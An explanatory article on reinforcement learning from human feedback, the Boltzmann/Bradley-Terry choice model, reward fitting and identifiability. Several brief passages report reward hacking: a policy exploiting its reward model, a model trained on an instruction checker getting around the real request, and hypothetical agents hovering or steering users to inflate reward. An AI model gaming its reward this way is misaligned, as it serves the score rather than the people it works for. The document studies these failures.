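# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the Boltzmann-rationality assumption

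## What RLHF is and what it assumes about human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a goal written by a programmer. People compare two samples of the system's behaviour and say which is better. A learning algorithm uses their answers to fit a reward function, which gives each piece of behaviour a number, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores highly. Researchers first made the method work on complex tasks in video games and simulated robotics. Developers have since applied it to language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

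RLHF treats a person's preference for one sample over another as evidence about the reward that person had in mind. This inference requires an assumption about how the reward leads to the choice. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people tend to choose the better option, err more often when the options are close in value, and have an error rate that follows a particular exponential formula. If the formula and several further conditions hold, unlimited comparisons would reveal the intended reward. Training can optimize a different reward just as smoothly when the formula is wrong.

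### A robot and a dining table

Reinforcement learning could train a robot arm to wipe a dining table. At each moment the scene is in some state (the positions of the arm, the crumbs and the cups), and the robot takes an action, a small movement of its joints. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to every state and action, and the return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of those numbers along it. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to increase the average return.

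Suppose the table's owners value each patch wiped clean at 1 and each cup knocked over at −2. These values define the intended reward, the reward function that encodes what the owners want. Three short clips show the robot at work. In clip A, it wipes three patches and leaves the cups alone, for a return of 3. In clip B, it wipes four patches but knocks over a cup, for a return of 2. In clip C, it wipes one patch, for a return of 1.

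Human feedback is useful here because the robot has no direct access to the patches and cups in the reward. It has camera pixels and joint angles, and a programmer would have to write the reward as a function of those. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses a table-cleaning robot as one example to motivate the method, because it is unclear how to construct a suitable reward function, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anybody.

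A person could convey the goal by demonstrating the task, but this is difficult when the machine has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. A person could also score every action as it happens, but training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in practice. RLHF instead fits a learned reward (also called the reward model) to a small sample of human judgements and uses it to score the rest. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the evaluators (the people who compare two behaviours and say which is better) saw pairs of clips one to two seconds long and spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair. Their judgements covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which nobody had a ready-made reward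 function.

Evaluators could also rate each clip out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to provide in some domains, and just as useful for learning human preferences.

The case for comparison carries over to text, where the state is the conversation so far, an action is the next word fragment, and a trajectory is a finished reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different language models, and asks which is better. There is no correct answer, but a reader may well prefer one. Lambert also notes that the method assumes evaluators have preferences and that a single number can summarise them. In his account, a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of reward into one.

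### Outer alignment

Fitting a reward to comparisons is an attempt at outer alignment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define the outer alignment problem as eliminating the gap between the "base objective", the loss or reward that drives training, and the programmers' intended goal. They contrast it with the inner alignment problem, which arises because a trained system may itself search for ways to achieve some objective, and that objective may differ from the base objective.

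In their toy example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. During training, every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may then head for the red objects. Outer alignment held, because the reward was exactly what the programmers wanted, but the agent learned to pursue something else.

In RLHF, outer alignment is the question of whether the learned reward is the intended one. The table-wiping robot could train on a perfect reward and still go wrong later, however carefully people made the comparisons. A wrong learned reward is a separate problem, and better training makes the robot pursue the wrong goal more faithfully.

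### The Boltzmann choice rule

A human model is the assumed rule that links an evaluator's intended reward to the choices an observer sees. Under Boltzmann rationality, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its return times a constant, β. Write R(i) for the return of option i. With n options on offer,

P(choose i) = exp(βR(i)) / [exp(βR(1)) + exp(βR(2)) + … + exp(βR(n))]

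The name "Boltzmann rationality" comes from statistical physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the model to many kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrations, physical corrections and switching a robot off. In each case they treat the person as choosing from a set of options. For a demonstration, this set is implicit. It consists of all the trajectories the person could have shown, and the learner may get it wrong. Comparisons avoid this problem because the options are the two clips on the screen.

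With only two options the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and that Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s as a way of ranking players from tournament results. Christiano and colleagues use it with β equal to 1, and look for the reward function that makes the evaluators' recorded choices most probable. They compare the learned reward to Elo ratings in chess. A difference in rating predicts which player wins, and a difference in return predicts which clip an evaluator picks. (On the usual Elo scale, one unit of return at β = 1 comes to about 174 rating points.)

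The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the evaluator chooses the better option. At β = 1, an evaluator prefers clip A to clip B, a reward gap of 1, with probability 73%, and clip A to clip C, a gap of 2, with probability 88%. At β = 0, the evaluator is equally likely to choose either clip in a pair, and as β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the better one approaches 100%.

| Gap in return | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
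|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98.2% | 99.995% |
| 4 | 50% | 88% | 98.2% | 99.97% | over 99.999% |

The same percentages recur along the diagonals of the table because the choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap. If we double the rewards, so that a wiped patch earns 2 and a knocked cup loses 4, and halve β, every choice probability stays the same. So β = 1 can't be read as a measure of human reliability unless the unit of reward is fixed.

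Many curves rise from 50% to 100%. The literature offers three main reasons for preferring this one, and they rest on quite different assumptions about the evaluator.

### Luce's choice axiom

In the late 1950s the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the exponential form from a consistency requirement. His Choice Axiom says that the probability of choosing an option must be the same whether a person picks it directly from a large set or first narrows the set and then picks from what remains. For example, an evaluator with β = 1 who sees all three clips at once picks A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. The chance of narrowing the choice to A or B is therefore 91.0%, and the chance of then picking A from that pair is 73.1%. Multiplying the two gives the same 66.5%.

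Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, give an equivalent condition that is easier to work with, namely that the odds of A against B are the same whatever else is on offer. Luce also assumed positivity, meaning that no option beats another every time. To derive the exponential form, we can choose any clip Z as a benchmark and define v(A) as the odds of A against Z, for every clip A. In a set that contains A, B and Z, the odds of A against B must be v(A)/v(B), and because odds do not depend on the rest of the set, they are the same in every other set that contains A and B. Probabilities sum to 1, so the probability of each option is its own v divided by the sum of all the v's in the set. Because of positivity, every v is above zero, so we can write v(A) = exp(α(A)) for some number α(A), which gives the Boltzmann form with α in place of βR.

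Luce later described his axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the phrase a precise sense. They prove that a pattern of random choice satisfies the axiom if and only if the chosen options are the best ones under some ordinary preference ranking and the probabilities among those options are consistent from one set to another. They consider positivity too restrictive because it can require people to sometimes choose plainly inferior options. Without positivity, the evaluator discards all but the best options, then uses the exponential formula to break ties. An evaluator who never chooses clip C over clip A can therefore satisfy the Choice Axiom and still violate the Boltzmann rule.

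There is a larger gap between α and the return. Luce's theorem shows that some score α for each option accounts for the choices, but it gives no reason to think that α is β times the return under the intended reward. RLHF also has to assume this, and consistency axioms can't settle whether it is true because it depends on what evaluators attend to when they compare two clips.

### Maximising a noisy utility

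Economists usually derive the formula differently. In their derivation, the evaluator always picks the clip that seems best at the moment, and a clip's apparent value is βR plus a random term. If the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones. The Gumbel distribution is a skewed bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many draws, such as the highest river level of the year.

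The proof for two clips is short. Let d = β[R(A) − R(B)]. Clip A wins when B's random term is smaller than A's random term plus d. A Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), so if A's random term equals x, clip A wins with probability exp(−e^(−x−d)). Averaging over x with the Gumbel density e^(−x)·exp(−e^(−x)) and substituting t = e^(−x) gives the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) over t from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the two-option rule. Heckman's lecture slides *Probabilistic Choice Models* (2023) extend this to any number of options. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same spread is itself a Gumbel variable, so comparing one clip with the best of the others is again a two-option problem.

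On this account, β measures noise. The random term on each clip has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β in units of reward. At β = 1, this is larger than the reward gap between clip A and clip B, which is why the evaluator gets that pair wrong 27% of the time.

According to *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), the economist Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that, conversely, Luce's axioms and a technical condition he named translation completeness together imply that the noise has this extreme-value distribution. This result connects two of the justifications, but it is not evidence that either one describes how people choose.

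Nothing about human judgement implies that the noise must be Gumbel. L. L. Thurstone, whose 1927 work made pairwise comparison a scientific method, used the normal distribution instead. The two models give similar probabilities when the reward gap is small. Suppose a Thurstone evaluator is scaled to match a Boltzmann evaluator with β = 1 at a gap of 1, where both are right 73.1% of the time. At a gap of 2, the Thurstone evaluator is right 89.1% of the time and the Boltzmann evaluator 88.1%. Detecting that difference would take thousands of comparisons. Their error rates differ by a larger factor at a gap of 5, where the Thurstone evaluator errs about once in 1,000 comparisons and the Boltzmann evaluator about once in 150. A learner that assumes one kind of noise will therefore misinterpret rare errors by evaluators who have the other kind.

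In economists' models, the random term often stands for whatever the analyst cannot observe, and the chooser may be perfectly deterministic. Similarly, an evaluator who prefers clip B to clip A may not have made a mistake. The robot may have moved more quietly in clip B, and the reward model has no input for sound. The formula would fit such choices as well as it fits mistakes, but a reward function that treated them as noise would leave out something the evaluator wanted.

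### Maximum entropy with a satisfactory reward

Jeon and colleagues add a derivation that needs no account of how the evaluator thinks. They begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. They express this as the condition that the expected reward of the person's choice falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many probability distributions meet this condition, so Jeon and colleagues select the one with the greatest entropy (the most spread out), on the principle that any other would assume information the modeller does not have.

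To find this distribution, we maximise −Σ p(i) log p(i) while holding Σ p(i) at 1 and Σ p(i)R(i) at the satisfactory level, with a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to p(i) to zero gives log p(i) = constant + βR(i), where β is the multiplier on expected reward, and taking exponentials gives the Boltzmann rule. A larger shortfall ε means a smaller β. The best return among the three clips is 3 and choosing at random averages 2, so ε = 1 corresponds to β = 0. A shortfall of 0.42 corresponds to β = 1, and β grows without limit as ε goes to zero.

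Jeon and colleagues conclude from this derivation that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which overstates the result. Simon's satisficer accepts an option above a threshold and need not care how far above it is, whereas the derivation constrains only the average reward. For pairs of clips, the case that matters most in RLHF, maximizing entropy adds nothing. When two options have unequal returns, the expected reward already determines the choice probability, and for any such probability there is a β that reproduces it. The model's main assumption is that the same β applies to every pair, and the derivation does not justify this. At β = 1 the average shortfall is 0.27 for a gap of 1, 0.24 for a gap of 2 and 0.07 for a gap of 4, so an evaluator who accepted the same average shortfall on every pair would need a β that varied with the gap. The derivation does give a single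 β if the constraint applies to the average over all comparisons. The Boltzmann rule is then a sensible default for a modeller who knows only how well evaluators do overall, but the derivation does not show that they choose this way.

### What follows if evaluators obey the rule

Only differences in return affect the choices, so adding 10 to the return of both clips leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one clip is better than another, but not whether either is good. An evaluator choosing between two wrecked tables can give the same answers as one choosing between two nearly spotless ones. Because the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, Christiano and colleagues normalize the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before they train the policy on it.

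Under the Boltzmann rule, each extra unit of difference in return between two clips also divides the odds of a mistake by e^β. At β = 1, an evaluator facing a gap of 10 would choose wrongly about once in 22,000 comparisons. People make accidental errors, such as hitting the wrong key, more often than that. Christiano and colleagues, who brought the rule into deep reinforcement learning, therefore added a lapse rate to it. They assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, however large the gap, because human error never falls to zero. With that adjustment, evaluators choose the better clip at most 95% of the time.

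The most useful consequence of the Boltzmann rule is that a choice frequency converts directly into a difference in return. If p is the probability of choosing A over B, the log-odds of that choice, log(p/(1 − p)), equal β[R(A) − R(B)]. Because differences in return add, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If evaluators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each choice has log-odds of about 1, so A over C must have log-odds of about 2, or 88%. If they instead chose A over C 95% of the time, no assignment of returns to the three clips could fit all three percentages.

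RLHF can use the log-odds of evaluators' choices to learn how strongly they prefer something, as well as which option they prefer. Suppose evaluators choose a clip with one extra wiped patch over an otherwise identical clip 73% of the time, which makes a patch worth one unit of log-odds. They also choose A over B 73% of the time, and A has one wiped patch fewer than B and one more cup left standing. A cup must therefore be worth two patches. Evaluators who never erred would choose A over B every time, which would show only that a cup is worth more than one patch. RLHF infers the size of a preference entirely from how often evaluators err, so anything else that changes the frequency of errors also changes the learned reward. If some habit unrelated to cups or patches raised the share of evaluators choosing A over B from 73% to 88%, the fitted value of a cup would rise from two patches to three.

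## Fitting a reward function to human comparisons

Christiano and colleagues fit the reward model while the policy is still training. The policy produces clips, evaluators compare some of them, a fitting step updates the reward model, and the policy trains on the new reward and produces different clips. These processes run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing as the policy trains.

### Choosing pairs and recording answers

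An untrained policy produces the first clips. For the table-wiping robot, most of these would show the arm flailing. In the robotics experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage.

Evaluators' time is scarce, so the algorithm selects pairs that are likely to be informative. It keeps three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons so far. It then draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and sends evaluators the ones for which the three models' predictions of the winner differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

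The evaluator can choose either clip, "tie", or "can't tell". The algorithm stores the two clips with a pair of weights, μ(1) and μ(2), which are 1 and 0 if the first clip won and ½ and ½ for a tie. The two-option Boltzmann rule does not model ties or "can't tell" answers. Splitting a tie in half is a reasonable workaround, but the algorithm discards "can't tell" answers, which leaves the hardest situations to judge under-represented in the data.

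### The loss and one update by hand

Write P̂(1 over 2) for the probability that the two-option rule assigns to the first clip, with β = 1 and the learned reward in place of the intended one. The fitting step minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ(1) log P̂(1 over 2) + μ(2) log P̂(2 over 1)]

where the sum runs over all stored comparisons. For a clear choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip the evaluator picked.

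Suppose the table robot's reward model has two adjustable numbers, p for the value of a wiped patch and c for the value of a knocked cup. At present p = 1 and c = 0, so knocking a cup doesn't affect the return. Clip A (three patches) has a learned return of 3 and clip B (four patches and a knocked cup) has 4, which gives P̂(A over B) = 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The evaluator picks A, so the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

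The slope of the loss with respect to the gap in learned return, A minus B, is P̂ − μ(1) = 0.27 − 1 = −0.73. Gradient descent therefore moves the gap in A's favour. The gap equals −p − c, because A has one fewer patch and one fewer knocked cup than B, so p and c each fall by 0.73 times the step size. With a step size of 0.5, p drops to 0.63 and c to −0.37. The learned returns become 1.90 for A and 2.17 for B, P̂ rises to 0.43, and the loss falls to 0.84. If the evaluator had clicked "tie", the slope would have been 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.23, and p and c would have fallen less than a third as far.

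The update lowered the value of patches, although the table's owners like clean patches. One comparison can't show which of the two differences mattered to the evaluator. If the evaluator next picks A over C, which differ only in the number of patches, a second update raises p back to 0.85 and leaves c unchanged. Christiano and colleagues fit neural networks instead of two numbers, but the same slope determines the update, and training must also divide the credit for each clip among its 15 to 60 time steps. To limit overfitting, they normalise and average three models, and hold out about 37% of the comparisons from each model as a check.

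### Allowing for random answers

Their fit adjusts P̂ to include the 10% lapse rate for accidental errors, so the probability of choosing A becomes 0.9P̂ + 0.05.

This hardly affects the update above, where the slope changes from −0.73 to −0.61. It matters much more for surprising answers. If the learned returns put B ahead by 10 and the evaluator picks A, the plain rule gives a slope of almost exactly −1, and the adjusted rule gives −0.0008. Under the adjusted rule, that answer is more likely to be a slip than a judgement, so one wrong key press can't change the reward much. Without the adjustment, the fit would have to shrink its large reward gaps to account for such slips. However, the adjusted rule also discounts a correct answer when the reward model strongly favours the wrong option.

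### Why the comparisons have to be fresh

The reinforcement learning step treats the learned reward as if it came from the environment. Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods because they work well with a reward that changes during training. These methods make actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. Evaluators keep making comparisons throughout training, but at a falling rate, which in the robotics tasks had halved by the two-millionth frame.

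"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports an experiment in which all the comparisons were collected at the start, and the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Clips of an early policy cover only the situations that policy reaches, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and its predictions for other situations were unreliable. Further training then led the policy into situations where those predictions were wrong. This failure can occur without any evaluator error, since the labels in that experiment came from a program that judged every comparison correctly.

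### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method mainly on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid that function from the learner and used it to score the finished policy. Contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task supplied the human labels. For comparison, the researchers trained a second set of policies on labels from a synthetic oracle, a program that used the true reward to pick the clip with the higher return, and a third set directly on the true reward.

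On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. With 1,400 oracle labels, the learned reward produced slightly better policies than the true one, perhaps because it assigned positive reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. The human results are less reliable than the oracle results because each comes from a single run rather than an average of five, and because one of the researchers provided the labels for two of the tasks.

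Human labels clearly beat the oracle's on Ant, a four-legged robot that has to move to the right. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first and speed second, and this was a better guide for learning than the benchmark's own small bonus for staying upright. This is an odd success for reward learning, because the evaluators were working from a different objective from the one that scored the policy. For a contractor who followed those instructions literally, no amount of speed could also make up for falling over, whereas a sum of rewards allows that trade-off.

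The seven Atari games were harder. Contractors gave 5,500 labels per game, which took about five hours at an estimated cost of $36 on the US minimum wage. Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, eventually approached them on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours caused the shortfall.

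On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. The true reward is given only for passing a car, which an agent rarely manages by chance, while the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing one.

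These experiments are good evidence that comparisons can train a capable policy, but weaker evidence about the Boltzmann rule. The oracle never made a mistake, so its choices didn't follow the rule assumed in the fit, yet the policies still did well. A policy can score highly on the true reward even if the learned reward differs from it, as long as the two agree on the behaviour reached in training.

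### Language models

The procedure gets simpler when the system writes text. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on post-training, sets out the standard version. A prompt x comes from a dataset, the model writes a response y, and the reward model gives the whole response one number, r(x, y). One prompt and one response make a complete trajectory, so nobody has to divide credit among time steps. For a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the loss is

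loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))]

This is the cross-entropy loss from before, without the allowance for random answers and applied to a comparison with a clear winner. The usual reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number at the end of the response.

The robot clips generally began in different states, which made them harder to compare. With language models, both responses answer the same prompt. The drawback is that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out.

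Some developers have altered the loss. Meta's loss for Llama 2 also uses annotators' ratings of the responses, subtracting a margin from the reward gap so that strong preferences push the scores further apart. With the margin, the gap in learned reward no longer equals the log-odds of the choice. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

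Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of r(x, y) minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed. It keeps the policy's responses similar to the text that the reward model was trained on, which partly addresses the problem that arose with the Pong agent.

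### How much current training still uses human comparisons

Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, RLHF was almost a synonym for post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. By April 2025, Lambert was describing preference tuning as one of three parts of post-training, along with instruction tuning (imitating example answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, so training on them needs neither an evaluator nor a human model. But a program may check only part of what was asked. Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam to follow instructions such as length limits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that when a program checked only the constraint, the model learned to get around the actual request, so Reflection also required an AI judge's approval.

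Many tasks have no such test. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as still the predominant approach for them. Recent recipes rely mostly on AI feedback. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company no longer uses conventional reward models, which output a single score and depend on extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria), and DeepSeek reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, has a stage called RLHF that collects no new human labels. It takes prompts from a public preference dataset, ignores the preferences, and scores the model's responses with an existing open reward model.

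According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection uses human comparisons to calibrate AI judges, and an AI judge supplies the reward during training. Every two weeks, annotators compare fresh responses on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people labelling each pair. Regular relabelling proved necessary because annotators gave most weight to how fully a response covered the request when the model was weak, and more to focus as it improved. An early version of the recipe peaked and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The final judge did better, at least on one check. Reflection's automated comparisons predicted that Beam would beat a rival model 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

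Human comparisons therefore still matter in post-training, but often as a small sample for calibrating a judge and no longer as most of the data. This evidence comes from developers who release their models' weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that several of them, including the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, use rubric-like criteria, and notes that the documentation is often partial. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may rely more or less on human comparisons.

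### Whether the choice model carries over to AI judges

Developers commonly use the same Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward model to an AI judge's choices. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies the loss above to preference data and notes that such data often comes from AI judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the switch to AI feedback as substituting an AI proxy for the probability that a human prefers one response to another.

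The formula stays the same, but its justifications do not automatically apply, because they were about people who are noisy or who settle for a good enough option. A judge that returns the same verdict every time it sees a pair has no error rate from which to infer the size of a preference. Even a perfect fit would recover the judge's reward, which is the intended one only if the judge shares the evaluators' standards.

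Beam's training takes its reward from a judge's verdicts rather than from the choice model. The judge compares each response with a fixed reference answer and returns one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. Each verdict is assigned a number between 0 and 1, which is the reward. Reflection had also tried using the judge's numerical confidence in its preference, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that this gave near-maximal reward for marginal differences in quality, or for none. In Boltzmann terms, the judge behaved as if β were very large, so its confidence carried little information about how much better one response was. Reflection did fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results of automated contests between models, and used the resulting Elo ratings to track Beam's progress during training and to compare the finished model with others.

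## What it takes for the learned reward to be the intended one

Under ideal conditions, the learned reward ranks every policy as the intended reward would. Each of the proof's four lines depends on conditions that real evaluators may not meet. The learned reward recovers the returns of complete trajectories but not the reward for each step, though most of the remaining ambiguity does not affect the trained policy.

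### The recovery proof

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proved the result for Boltzmann-rational evaluators. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the following shorter version. Let R(A) be the return of trajectory A under the intended reward, and suppose that evaluators compare every pair of trajectories as often as we like.

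1. By the law of large numbers, the share of comparisons in which evaluators pick A over B settles at P(A over B).
2. Under the two-option rule, the log-odds of that choice are β[R(A) − R(B)], so each pair reveals this quantity.
3. Choose any trajectory Z as a reference, and let the learned return R̂(A) be the log-odds of A against Z. Then R̂(A) = βR(A) − βR(Z). The last term is the same for every A, so the learned returns are the intended ones multiplied by β and shifted by a constant.
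4. A policy π produces each trajectory A with some probability π(A), and its expected return is J(π) = Σ π(A)R(A). Because the probabilities sum to 1, its expected learned return is βJ(π) − βR(Z). As β is positive, one policy beats another on the learned return exactly when it beats it on the intended return.

If three trajectories X, Y and Z have returns of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1, evaluators pick X over Z 88.1% of the time and Y over Z 73.1% of the time. The log-odds of these choices are 2 and 1, so the learned returns are 2, 1 and 0 if Z's return is set to 0, or 0, −1 and −2 if X's is set to 0. A policy that always produces Y then has an expected return of 1 on the first scale and −1 on the second. A policy that produces X 60% of the time and Z 40% of the time has expected returns of 1.2 and −0.8, so it leads by 0.2 on both scales.

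Practitioners don't compute these log-odds directly, because fitting the reward model estimates them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the average cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the evaluators' choice probabilities and the model's. The divergence is zero only when the two match. With unlimited data, a reward model that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces the choice probabilities, and so the log-odds, on the pairs that evaluators compare.

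### Rewards for individual steps

Many reward functions produce the same returns. Most of this freedom comes from potential shaping. Write r(s, a, s′) for the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number and gives zero to states where the task has ended. Potential shaping replaces r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

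Here γ is the discount factor, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. When γ = 1, the return is the plain sum from before. Along a trajectory, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, leaving only −Φ of the starting state.

Suppose the table robot moves its arm to some crumbs and then wipes them, which ends the task. The intended reward is 0 for the movement and 1 for the wipe. If Φ is 5 when the arm is over the crumbs and 0 otherwise, then at γ = 1 the shaped reward is 5 for the movement and −4 for the wipe. The return is still 1, and the shaped reward ranks complete trajectories correctly, but anyone who checked it step by step would conclude that the robot's trainers wanted to discourage wiping.

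Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other change except positive rescaling can make a worse policy optimal unless we assume more about the environment. For example, a bonus of 5 for reaching the crumbs, with no matching penalty for leaving them, would reward a robot for moving its arm back and forth.

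Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined about the reward given unlimited data of several kinds. The Boltzmann rows assume that the learner knows β. If it doesn't, positive rescaling must be added to the second column of both rows.

| Evaluators' choices | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann, between segments of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Boltzmann, between complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for unreachable steps |
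| Errorless, between segments of any length | Positive rescaling and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |
| Errorless, between complete trajectories | Potential shaping as above, positive rescaling and rewards for unreachable steps; in some environments, more |
| Errorless, between gambles over complete trajectories | Potential shaping as above, positive rescaling and rewards for unreachable steps |

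The second row follows from the recovery proof and the following argument. Suppose r and r′ give returns that differ by the same constant on every complete trajectory. Take any state s that the robot can reach, fix one path to it, and consider every way of continuing from there. The beginnings are identical, so the continuation's return under r minus its return under r′ is the same for every continuation. Call this difference Φ(s). If a continuation begins with action a and a step to s′, its return is the reward for that step plus γ times the return of the rest. Subtracting the return under r′ from the return under r gives Φ(s) = r(s, a, s′) − r′(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the shaping formula. So any two reward functions that can't be distinguished using evaluators' choices differ by potential shaping on every step the robot can reach.

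Comparisons of segments reveal more, because a segment can stop halfway. In the example above, a preference for the wipe over the movement would rule out the reward of 5 and −4. Skalse and colleagues prove the first row by letting evaluators compare a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero. The log-odds of that choice, divided by β, equal the reward for the step. People probably could not make such a comparison reliably for one small movement of a robot arm. If all segments have the same number of steps, as is common, adding the same constant to the reward for every step also leaves the choices unchanged. Skalse and colleagues leave the exact effect of limits on segment length to future work.

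Errors in the learned reward for unreachable steps are harmless until the environment changes. If the table is bolted to the floor, no trajectory shows the robot tipping it over, and the learned reward for tipping it could be anything. If the robot later worked at a table without bolts, its behaviour would depend on how the reward model happened to extrapolate.

Demonstrations determine the reward less precisely than comparisons do. Suppose that wiping beside a cup leaves it standing 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and topples it 10% of the time, for a reward of −1. The average reward is 0.8. Rewards of 0 when the cup stands and 8 when it falls have the same average, so a demonstrator's choice of actions can't distinguish this alternative from the intended reward. If a heavier cloth toppled the cup half the time, the intended reward would average 0 and the alternative 4. Skalse and colleagues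 prove that when the chances of each outcome change, a reward learned from demonstrations can give the affected actions any average. An evaluator's comparison of a clip of a standing cup with one of a falling cup directly distinguishes the two rewards, because the intended reward is higher for the first clip and the alternative is higher for the second.

### When a leftover constant matters

With language models, the comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant, which can differ for each prompt. Suppose the intended rewards for two replies to a tax question are 2 and 0, and the learned rewards are 102 and 100. The policy chooses the reply but not the question, so the extra 100 doesn't affect which reply it should choose.

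The constant does matter if a developer compares scores across prompts. A filter that kept only replies scoring above 50 would keep the bad answer to the tax question and might discard an excellent poem. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw scores as absolute values. The constant could also become harmful if training added up rewards over several turns of a conversation, because the model could increase its total reward by steering the user towards questions with a large constant.

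Adding a constant to the reward at every step is more dangerous, because the policy may control the number of steps. Suppose the robot can finish the table in 20 steps for a return of 3, or hover over the last crumbs and stop after 100 steps for a return of 2. If the learned reward is 0.05 too high at every step, the totals become 4 and 7, and the robot learns to hover. If it were 0.05 too low, it would favour stopping early. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal either error, since both clips gain or lose the same amount. Normalising the learned reward to a mean of zero sets the constant by convention, without regard to how long the task should take.

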